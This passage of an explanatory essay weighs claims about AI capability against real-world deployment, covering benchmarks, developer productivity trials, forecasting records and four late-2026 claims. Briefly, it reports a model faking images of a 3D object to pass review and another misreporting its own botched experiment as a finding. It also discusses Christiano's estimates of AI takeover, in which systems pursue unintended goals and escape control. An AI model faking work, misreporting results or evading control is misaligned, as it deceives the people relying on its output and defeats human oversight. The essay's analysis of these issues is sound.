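| Capability | A model passes a test of legal research | A problem that developers don't yet know how to solve |
| Reliable product | A research tool gives correct citations day after day | Rare errors, high running costs, slow answers |
| Adoption | Firms buy the tool and lawyers use it | Confidentiality, liability, training, annual budgets |
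| Reorganised work | Firms change who does the research and how they bill for it | Habit, contracts, professional rules |
| Measured output | Lawyers complete more cases per hour worked | Slow courts, and statistics that miss better quality |

The gap between capability and deployment can be wide even for the best model available. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads a benchmark index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, but *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that it took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task. It also waited more than four minutes before starting to answer. That is acceptable for an overnight search through legal documents but too slow for a customer on the phone. The barrier may not last long, since Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) advertises a lower price than the previous version and up to 30%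 more speed.

Even a useful product may not show up in national statistics. Todd reports that AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025. If it saved a hypothetical 20% of the time on each of those tasks, the total saving would be about 1.1% of working time (0.057 × 0.2). Economists would struggle to distinguish that from normal fluctuations in growth.

### Whether diffusion sets the pace

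Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, argue that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when companies develop it. A long chain of causes connects the two, and many of the limits on what AI can do lie outside the system. For example, a model can't give itself a medical licence or change a hospital's budget. They conclude that even an AI that improved its own design couldn't remove those limits, and that faster progress in the laboratory needn't bring equally fast change elsewhere.

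In their original essay, published earlier that year, Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI with electricity. Factory owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor and leaving everything else in place. The large gains came decades later, after they had redesigned their buildings and production lines around electric power. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's transformative effects to take decades too.

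One reply is that AI's impacts could speed up after a slow start. oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that the impacts may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. A more specific reply is that AI can speed up its own adoption. Unlike an electric motor, which couldn't redesign a factory, an AI agent can read a company's manuals, connect itself to old databases and rewrite software that obstructs it. Leopold Aschenbrenner made this argument in "Situational Awareness", where he imagined a "drop-in remote worker" that a company could take on much like a new employee. He thought the economic effect could come rather suddenly because companies wouldn't have to reorganise much to use such a worker.

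There is some evidence for this in software. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 and its sister model helped its engineers complete "otherwise-infeasible software migrations", and moving a company off an old system is one of the tasks that slow adoption. The AI Futures Project cites annualised revenue of more than $500 million for Anthropic's coding tool by September 2025, with usage up more than tenfold in three months. But programmers can adopt new tools unusually easily, because they can install a tool themselves, test its output within minutes and discard whatever fails.

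An agent can't hurry a clinical trial, because patients need time to recover or relapse, and it can't accept legal responsibility for a wrong diagnosis. Which side is right therefore depends on how much of the delay in each industry comes from work that someone could do on a computer. That share may be large in software, while most of the delay in medicine probably has other causes, so both sides could be right about different parts of the economy.

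### Complete jobs instead of test questions

A test made of real paid work comes closer than an exam to measuring a product. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) uses 240 freelance projects, including architectural drawings, video animation, games and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent received the same brief and files as the professional. Three evaluators compared the two results and decided, by majority vote, whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equal to the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects that passed.

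In October 2025, the best of six agents succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or about six. These were mostly small jobs, worth a total of $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the agents' submissions and missing parts in 36%. Some agents delivered eight seconds of video when the client asked for eight minutes, or drew a house whose appearance changed from one view to the next.

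Progress since then has been very fast. *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report by 新智元, gives the results up to July 2026, and Anthropic announced the latest result in November.

| Date | Best agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Better models account for only part of the rise, because the testing conditions also changed. For the July round, the testers added a second agent that acted as a demanding client, opening the files and sending faulty work back for correction. They also let Fable 5 spend up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models. A buyer can use such methods too, so the improvement is real, but the $150 limit is high relative to the $200 median cost of having a person do the project.

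The July round also showed that AI work can be hard to check. When the testers tried using AI judges instead of people, the judges overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold. On one job, GPT-5.5 had submitted faked pictures of a 3D object, which only someone who opened the 3D model itself could detect. The human evaluators in the original study needed an average of 11 minutes per project, but they could compare the work with a professional's finished version, which a paying client doesn't have.

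Mazeika and colleagues also left out projects that involve talking to the client or working in a team, and they warn that an agent with a perfect score might still do worse than people at such work. Even so, people who cited the 2.5% in late 2025 as proof that AI couldn't do real jobs were relying on a figure that went out of date within months.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested AI models on their own employer's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements for a human employee. Hong and colleagues count that as failure because a manager would have rejected or returned every piece of work. On one task, GPT-6 Astra gave the models in an experiment too small a budget, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported those failures as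 a finding about the models, which a reader who saw only the finished report might have believed.

Scores like these can rise for a long time without much economic effect, because an employer who still has to check and repair everything saves some time but can't hand the task over. A modest further improvement may have a large effect if it lets the model meet all the requirements, since the employer can then stop doing the task. Epoch AI has already reached that point with basic charts, which it now partly automates.

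The following month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six newer models met the employee standard either. This result and the 41.3% on freelance projects can both be true because the two tests use different work and different standards. Hong and colleagues had also removed the chart task from their test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it, which made it more likely that they would find no model meeting the standard.

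### Programmers' speed and programmers' output

Researchers have often measured AI's effect on programmers, and the results depend a good deal on what they measure. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run for METR with 16 developers. The developers listed 246 tasks on large, established projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7.

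The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI. Specialists in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of nearly 40%. The 16 developers, though experts, misjudged the direction of the effect on their own work even after the trial, which is a reason to be cautious about testimonials.

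The trial is weaker evidence about AI in general. The margin of error ran from 2% to 39%, and the developers already knew their code extremely well, which left AI less to contribute. Becker and colleagues said the result didn't mean AI was useless in other settings or that later models wouldn't help in this one.

METR (2026) then tried to repeat the measurement with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the original developers took part again, and AI now seemed to reduce their time by 18%, with a margin of error from 38% less time to 9% more. For new recruits the reduction was 4%, with a margin of error from 15% less time to 9% more. Both ranges include no effect.

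METR considers even these figures unreliable because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably put off others. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. If AI halves the time on five out of ten one-hour tasks and makes no difference to the rest, the true saving is 25%. If a developer holds back three of the tasks that AI speeds up, the researchers will measure a saving of only 14% on the remaining seven.

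Some developers in METR's trial ran several agents at once and couldn't say how long each task had taken. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but it calls its data very weak evidence of the size of the increase. As AI becomes more useful, fewer people are willing to work without it, so trials that require them to do so get harder to run.

Counting what programmers produce avoids that problem. Becker and colleagues cite earlier studies of real programming work in which AI raised measures such as the number of code changes or lines of code by 14% to 51%. But they point out that a programmer can also raise these counts by splitting the same work into smaller pieces or writing wordier code.

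Faster coding also needn't bring an equal rise in finished software, because writing code is only part of making it. If coding takes a share f of the time before a release and AI makes it s times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before, then:

releases compared with before = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s)

Suppose AI raises coding activity by 180%, to 2.8 times its old level. If coding had taken 36% of the time, and if activity is a fair measure of speed, the formula gives only a 30% rise in releases. Even instant coding would raise releases by only 56%, unless people also found faster ways to decide what to build, review it and test it. The gain will be smaller if some of the extra code is of little use.

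In such a case, a promoter could truthfully cite the 180% and a sceptic the 30%. Releases are the better measure of whether AI makes programmers more productive, though even they are weak evidence of whether customers got better software.

### Adoption and profits

US Census Bureau surveys have found that businesses' use of AI is much more common in information industries, such as software and publishing, than in sectors such as construction. That gap is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, since every industry can buy the same models. But the Bureau counts a business as a user whether it has rebuilt its whole operation around AI or has one employee who drafts letters with it.

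Using AI doesn't always raise profits. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2025*, about 39% of respondents reported that AI had some effect on their company's operating profit. McKinsey advises companies on adopting AI, so it has no obvious reason to publish a disappointing number. The 39% figure doesn't show how large the effects were. Profit is also a poor measure of usefulness in a competitive industry. If every firm cuts its costs with AI, competition may force them all to lower prices, and customers will get the benefit.

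### Testing the rule about forecasts

Respondents to the AI Digest survey came close on most of the benchmarks but did worse on real-world questions, overestimating public concern and underestimating revenue. Because those errors went in both directions, the survey seems to only partly support the common rule of thumb of believing forecasts of what AI will be able to do and treating forecasts of its effects as hype.

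| Forecast | Forecast value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Digest survey: annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| AI Digest survey: Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, end of 2025 | 2% | 0.625% |
| Most LEAP forecasters: work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% | 5.7% |
| AI 2027: annualised revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
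| Machine-learning experts: time saved by AI in METR's first trial | 38% | Tasks took 19% longer |

For the revenue forecast, the survey gave respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion a year, but part of it was months old, and Epoch AI puts the true figure at about $6.4 billion. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year. Revenue grew nearly fivefold, and tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion, so most of the error came from underestimating growth. Even in AI 2027, a scenario that many readers considered wild, the leading company earned far less in September 2026 than Anthropic did, although overall AI progress was slower than in the scenario.

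Revenue measures adoption rather than benefit, since some customers may be paying for experiments that they will abandon. Most forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by late 2026, and Todd reports that none had appeared. He had written in 2025 that most of the economy would probably "continue pretty much as normal for a while". Those forecasts were sound, though predicting little change in something as large as GDP is usually safe.

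The other half of the rule also fails. Researchers' forecasts about mathematics were purely about capability, and they were wrong by decades. The AI Digest respondents also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risk to "high" during 2025, and OpenAI did raise it. The respondents had doubted that models could give meaningful help to people without expert training.

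There is a better case that AI's effects on society are harder to predict than its capabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 story about the years to 2026, whose technical predictions they call "eerily accurate". They say its predictions about society weren't even right in direction overall, and that Kokotajlo conceded this. They add that AI companions surprised most observers, while the widely predicted manipulation of elections with AI hadn't materialised by September 2025. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters do worse on such questions partly because they have less good data to extrapolate from.

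If so, a listener should allow for larger errors in both directions when a forecast concerns impact, but shouldn't assume it is too high. Halving every impact forecast would have improved the one about public concern but made the ones about revenue much worse.

### From "can" to "will replace", and from "not yet" to "doesn't work"

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that "people should stop training radiologists now", because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Software can now match radiologists at some narrow scan-reading tasks. But radiologists also talk to other doctors, carry out procedures and take responsibility for difficult cases. The New York Times reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic employed 55% more of them than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images.

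Other speakers make the same move from a task to an occupation. Someone might cite the Remote Labor Index to say that AI can do 41% of freelance work, and then that it will replace 41% of freelancers. The first statement is too broad because the index leaves out many kinds of project. The second also assumes that clients know in advance which projects the agent will get right, that checking the work costs little, and that lower prices won't lead people to order more of it. Each assumption may be true, but a test score isn't evidence for any of them.

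Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, separates claims about tasks from claims about employment. He called Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, which he defined as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. He pointed out that this definition excludes most jobs, because using a computer is only one of the many tasks they involve. Repeating his verdict without the definition turns a claim about tasks into a claim about employment.

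Sceptics make the opposite mistake when they argue that AI hasn't changed the economy and therefore doesn't work. GDP and other national statistics would look much the same today whether the systems were useless or worked well but most firms hadn't yet reorganised around them. Some critics also still cite METR's first trial as proof that AI slows programmers down, but it tested early-2025 tools in a demanding setting, and METR now thinks developers are probably faster with newer ones.

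A lack of impact becomes evidence about an AI system if it lasts, as when a company has used the system for three years, redesigned its work around it and still can't find any savings. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has suggested that models are becoming more impressive at the rate predicted by people who expect AGI soon, but more useful only at the slower rate predicted by people who expect it late. Epoch AI thinks the survey largely supports him, with revenue as a possible exception.

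Some claims combine capability with deployment or impact, such as an executive's prediction that AI will replace customer-service staff by 2028. A listener can usually separate the two parts by asking about each in turn.

| | Capability | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| What does the claim predict? | Which customer requests will the software resolve, and how often will it be right? | Which number will change: staff, wages, costs or customer satisfaction? |
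| Under what conditions? | How much will each call cost, and will a person check the answers? | Who has to buy the software, approve it and reorganise the work? |
| What is the evidence? | Who tested it, and on whose calls? | Which companies already use it, and what happened to their staff numbers? |
| By when? | When will it reach that standard? | How long after that will the number move? |

The executive should also say how to score the prediction if the software passes every test by 2028 but the call centres keep their staff.

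## Applying the markers together to four current claims

Most claims about AI carry several markers at once. An executive may name a date, cite a trend, sell the product in question and have a poor record. For a single marker, the rule is to multiply the odds that a claim is accurate by the marker's likelihood ratio. With several markers, the rule becomes:

odds after = odds before × first ratio × second ratio × third ratio, and so on

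This works only if the markers are independent given whether a claim is accurate. Among claims that turn out to be accurate, those with one marker must be no more likely than the others to have a second, and the same must hold among inaccurate claims.

Dates and trends probably fail this test, because extending a trend is one of the easiest ways to arrive at a date. The table shows an invented collection of 1,000 claims, of which 300 proved accurate. Dates and trends each appear in 60% of the accurate claims and 30% of the inaccurate ones, so each marker has a ratio of 2.

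| Markers | Accurate | Inaccurate | Share accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date and trend | 150 | 175 | 46% |
| Date only | 30 | 35 | 46% |
| Trend only | 30 | 35 | 46% |
| Neither | 90 | 455 | 17% |

A listener who multiplies by both ratios turns odds of 30 to 70 into 120 to 70, and concludes that a claim with both markers has a 63% chance of being accurate. The true figure is 46%, the same as for a claim with only one marker. With five markers that overlapped in the same way, this mistake would give an estimate of 93%.

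Calculating the second ratio only from claims that already have the first marker avoids double counting. Here, 83% of the accurate dated claims cite a trend, and so do 83% of the inaccurate dated ones. The second ratio is therefore 1, which means that citing a trend is no further evidence that a dated claim is accurate.

Doing this for real claims would take a lot of data, because six yes-or-no markers can occur in 64 combinations, and each combination would need enough scored claims to give a usable percentage. Sarma and colleagues report that too few AGI forecasts have resolved even to check calibration, so any ratio a listener applies to such a claim today is largely a guess.

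The markers are still useful as questions, and applying them to four claims from late 2026 shows how much they can help a listener. The claims come from a drug company, the staff of an AI company, a researcher who warns of disaster, and three researchers who expect society to change more slowly than the technology.

### An AI-designed drug in its final trials

In September 2026 Insilico Medicine, a Hong Kong-listed biotechnology company, announced that it had given the first patient a dose in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib. The drug treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a progressive scarring of the lungs, and Phase 3 is normally the last stage of testing before a company applies for approval. The company credits AI with identifying the drug's biological target and helping to create the molecule. The trial's lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well,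 which would put it between September 2029 and September 2030.

That forecast has dates, but the condition "if things go well" means it wouldn't be wrong if the drug didn't work, which is the most likely kind of failure. A checkable version would be that China's drug regulator will approve rentosertib for this disease by 9 September 2030, with a probability attached. Someone who gives the trial a 50% chance of success, and a successful drug an 80% chance of approval in time, should put the probability at 40%. The forecast has to name the country because Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* describes a Phase 3 trial in China and a separate study in the United States.

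The timetable looks possible but tight. The trial will follow about 320 patients for 52 weeks, according to PharmaShots' *Insilico Medicine Advances AI-Designed IPF Drug Rentosertib into P-III Trial*. If the analysis and the regulator's review together take another year, Insilico must recruit all the patients within one year to meet the earlier date, or two years to meet the later one.

The main evidence that the drug works comes from an earlier trial with 71 patients at 22 sites in China, which MedPath describes as double-blind and placebo-controlled. After 12 weeks, on average, patients taking 60 mg once a day could force out 98.4 millilitres more air in one breath than at the start, while those on the placebo could force out 20.3 millilitres less. This is far better evidence than a staged demonstration. But the trial had four groups averaging only 18 patients each, so a few unusual patients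 could account for much of the difference. Insilico Medicine (2026) also highlighted one dose out of three, and a company will naturally highlight the dose that did best.

This forecast is better based on how often drugs for lung scarring have succeeded in large trials after doing well in small ones. Trends in AI capability don't help much. Insilico calls this the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI, so there is no record of how other such drugs have done at this stage.

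Citeline reports that Insilico decided to skip a Phase 2b trial in China and go straight to Phase 3 as it prepared to sell shares to the public. The company had a financial reason to do this, because a late-stage drug makes it more attractive to investors. But a large trial is expensive and a failure would be very public, so the decision is also some evidence that the managers believe in the drug.

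Approval would mean real deployment rather than a test score, but for only one drug. *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026) reports that the chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters that if rentosertib outperforms the standard treatment and changes the course of the disease, it will be "the first and only of its kind". The trial compares the drug with a placebo, so it doesn't directly test whether the drug beats existing ones. Neither success nor failure would settle whether AI finds better drugs, since drugs discovered without AI also sometimes pass and sometimes fail. Settling that would require comparing the success rates of many drugs of both kinds.

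### A Nobel-level discovery by 2030

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of the Anthropic staff who responded to a survey, and 39% of US adults, expect that AI "will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030". The survey took place in August 2026 and covered 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults, according to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). The samples are too large for chance to explain the gap, but the employees who chose to respond may be more enthusiastic than their colleagues.

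The 91% is a share of people, not a probability. If those 91% each gave such a discovery a 60% chance and the other 9% gave it 40%, the average estimate among staff would be about 58%.

It would also be hard to say in 2030 who had been right. Nobel committees often wait many years before honouring a discovery, and there is no Nobel Prize for mathematics, where AI has had its greatest successes. Some people would already describe the Navier–Stokes solution as Nobel-level. The words "able to" would also let a supporter say that AI has the ability before it has discovered anything. In one checkable version of the claim, nine Nobel laureates in the sciences would be appointed now as judges. The claim would count as correct if, by 31 December 2030, at least five of them agreed that an AI system had supplied the central idea of a discovery that deserved a prize, and that other laboratories had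 confirmed the discovery.

The recent results in mathematics are the strongest support for the staff's view because they show that AI can produce ideas that experts had missed for decades. But a discovery in physics, chemistry or medicine usually needs experiments, which take time and which a computer can't check the way it can check a proof. There is no series of past AI discoveries at this level to extrapolate from, so forecasters have to judge how far the success in mathematics will carry over to other sciences. Researchers who made a similar judgement about how far success on contest problems would carry over to research mathematics were much too pessimistic.

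Anthropic gains if investors and customers share its staff's expectations, and people who expect rapid progress are more likely to work there. Its staff also see new models first, although the Korean summary reports that the two groups had similar views of what AI can do now. But among people who use AI at work, 59% of the staff, compared with 26% of the adults, said it cuts the time for a task by three quarters or more. Over half of the staff expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their job. They may be well informed about this, because many of them write software or do AI research, where the tools are unusually good, but they may be no better informed than other people about biology.

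If the pattern in Todd's scoring continues, the staff's view will prove more accurate than the public's. But he scored company leaders rather than employees, and over eighteen months rather than four years.

An outside panel's forecasts concern a different milestone from the staff's, so the two don't necessarily conflict. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and expected this in 2050 if it happened at all. The median superforecaster said 2047. The panel defined AGI as an AI that outperforms the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A system could make one great discovery long before it met that standard. The panel has also underestimated the speed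 of progress on nearer-term questions, including time horizons.

The Nobel question concerns capability, but the researchers also used the survey to estimate economic impact. When they put people's answers into an economic model, US growth in 2030 came out at 5.4% for the median adult and 17.1% for the median member of Anthropic's staff. The second figure combines the staff's beliefs about AI with the model's assumptions about how saved time turns into output, so it would be a mistake to report that they expect growth of 17%.

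These considerations give some reason to think the public expects too little, but they don't support any particular probability of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030.

### A high risk of AI takeover within three years

Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. He helped invent the technique of training chatbots on human feedback and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano opened a series of lectures in Toronto on 9 November 2026 by saying there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and "call the shots", and even the US president would be powerless to stop them.

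He gave rough numbers in Toronto and in an interview a week later with Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*.

| Event | Period | Condition | Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | One year | None | "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" |
| AI takeover | One year | Developers take no precautions that slow them much | "significantly more than a 10% risk" |
| Superintelligence | One year | No slowdown | "maybe a 1/3 chance" |
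| AI takeover | Three years | Development continues as fast as possible | "something like a coin flip" |

News reports made some of these statements sound more certain. The headline *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) is a fair reading of Christiano's words, but they would also fit 6% or 15%. According to Wells's subtitle, Christiano said that AI "will probably kill most of us". He actually said that a takeover is about as likely as not if development continues at full speed, and that many people would then be "reasonably likely" to die.

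The estimates are consistent with one another, though they could all be wrong. According to Patel, Christiano thinks no current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. If control failed half the time, a one-third chance of superintelligence would mean a takeover risk of about 17% in the first year, which is significantly more than 10%.

A single outcome is usually weak evidence against a stated risk. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of a takeover within three years at 5%, while Christiano puts it at 50%. If there is no takeover by November 2029, the sceptic will have given that outcome a 95% chance and Christiano 50%, a ratio of 1.9. Someone who initially found them equally credible should then be about 66% confident in the sceptic's estimate. For a single year, with risks of 10% and 1%, the ratio is only 1.1, so an uneventful 2027 would provide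 almost no evidence either way. A takeover would support Christiano's forecast, but too late for the confirmation to help anyone.

The condition makes the claim even harder to test. The coin-flip estimate applies only if development continues at full speed, so if governments slow it down, nobody will learn whether the estimate was right. A warning can persuade people to act and so prevent the outcome that would have confirmed it.

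The steps that come before a takeover are easier to test. AI systems would have to become far more capable than people, pursue goals that nobody intended, and escape every attempt to stop them. The first step can be tested by whether, by 16 November 2027, outside judges find that AI outperforms the best human experts at a fixed list of computer-based jobs. Christiano's probability for this would be about one in three. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo makes a similar forecast, giving more than a 50% chance that AI research will speed up so sharply before 2029 that AI surpasses every human expert. The researcher Ege Erdil gives it about 20%. The result will favour Kokotajlo's forecast over Erdil's by a ratio of at least 2.5 if this happens, and Erdil's over Kokotajlo's by at least 1.6 if it doesn't.

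Kokotajlo and Erdil also differ about 2027. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year. Erdil's forecast, which would be much easier to grade, is for AI that can beat any video game on Steam and robots that can fold laundry at roughly human speed.

The measured trends are mainly relevant to the first step. Constantin reports that Christiano changed his view partly because AI systems had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. Christiano also cited METR's work on how quickly AI is advancing at Anthropic. Neither shows what goals a superintelligence would have or whether its developers could control it. For those steps, Christiano relies on arguments about how training works, which can't be extrapolated the way a measured trend can.

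His interests don't explain the claim well. He told Patel that AI developers should stop improving their training algorithms "right now", until their security is good enough to prevent theft. OpenAI could lose heavily from such a pause, although he said he was speaking as a private citizen. His research centre, like other safety organisations, might attract more support if people feared a takeover. His willingness to argue against OpenAI's commercial interest suggests that he believes the claim, but sincerely held beliefs are often wrong.

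His past estimates were much lower. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, he once put the overall chance of an AI takeover at 22%, and in an earlier interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Paul Christiano*, he gave timelines of 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. To his credit, he hasn't spent years predicting that disaster is three years away. But people who revise their forecasts sharply after a few months of news can also go too far, as Ajeya Cotra seems to have done with time horizons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, observes that, apart from the timing, Christiano could have described much the same danger in 2016. The three-year date is the part of his claim that depends on recent evidence.

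Taken as a whole, this is a claim about impact, and the most extreme one possible. The markers can't establish whether 50%, 5% or some other figure is right. Even a long record of accurate forecasts would help little, because the participants in the 2022 tournament who forecast best were no more or less worried about catastrophe than the others.

### The claim that people and organisations will set the pace

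In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society, but at a pace "bottlenecked by the speed of human and organizational change more than progress in capabilities". The claim builds on Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier comparison of AI with electricity. It is about impact and gives no date or threshold.

A claim like this can still be right, even without a date. Someone in 1890 who said that electricity would transform factories only after their owners had redesigned them would have been correct, and would have shown owners where to look for the gains. Kapoor and colleagues' claim also has a consequence that people can observe, which is that a sudden jump in what AI can do shouldn't bring an equally sudden change in how most people work.

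The claim is hard to test because "more than" compares two causes that operate together. One test would be to choose twenty jobs now and record when an AI system could first do each job to an employee's standard at an acceptable price, and when half the firms in the industry were using AI for it. If the gaps between those dates were still several years long in 2035, while AI had kept improving quickly, the claim would look right. If the gaps had shrunk to a few months, it would look wrong, because better AI would have overcome the obstacles by itself.

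The Forecasting Research Institute's panel survey provides a cruder test, with a 2040 deadline. It asked experts how AI's impact by then would rank on a ten-point scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, where electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, they gave level 8 a 35% chance, level 9 a 24% chance and level 10 an 11% chance. An impact on the scale of agriculture within fourteen years would be hard to reconcile with Kapoor and colleagues' view that slow-moving organisations set the pace. The experts therefore see about a one-in-three chance of an outcome that would count against that view.

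AI companies' revenue has so far grown faster than almost anyone forecast, while productivity and employment statistics show little effect from AI. Patel asked Christiano why revenue growth was slowing if AI progress had doubled in speed. Slow adoption could explain the slowdown, but so could falling prices or a shortage of chips.

Kapoor and colleagues also cite their own experiments, in which AI agents attempted open-ended AI research and expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on such work and on tasks with easily checked answers. That result is a good reason to expect slower change than the benchmarks suggest, but it doesn't support the claim about organisations, because if AI can't yet do open-ended research, the obstacle there is AI's limited ability.

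The three researchers published their claim while launching a non-profit, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, which would have less to study if the bottlenecks proved unimportant. However, they plan to repeat their experiments regularly with newer models, and the results could contradict their claim. The most relevant part of their record is Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 argument that scaling would run out, which also had no date and was a poor guide to the next two years. This time the researchers say they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly.

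Their claim and Christiano's could both be true, though they may seem to contradict each other. Patel reports that Christiano thinks a system trained entirely inside a data centre could already be beyond human control. Such a system wouldn't have to wait for hospitals and law firms to change how they work, so slow adoption in the wider economy would be little protection against it.
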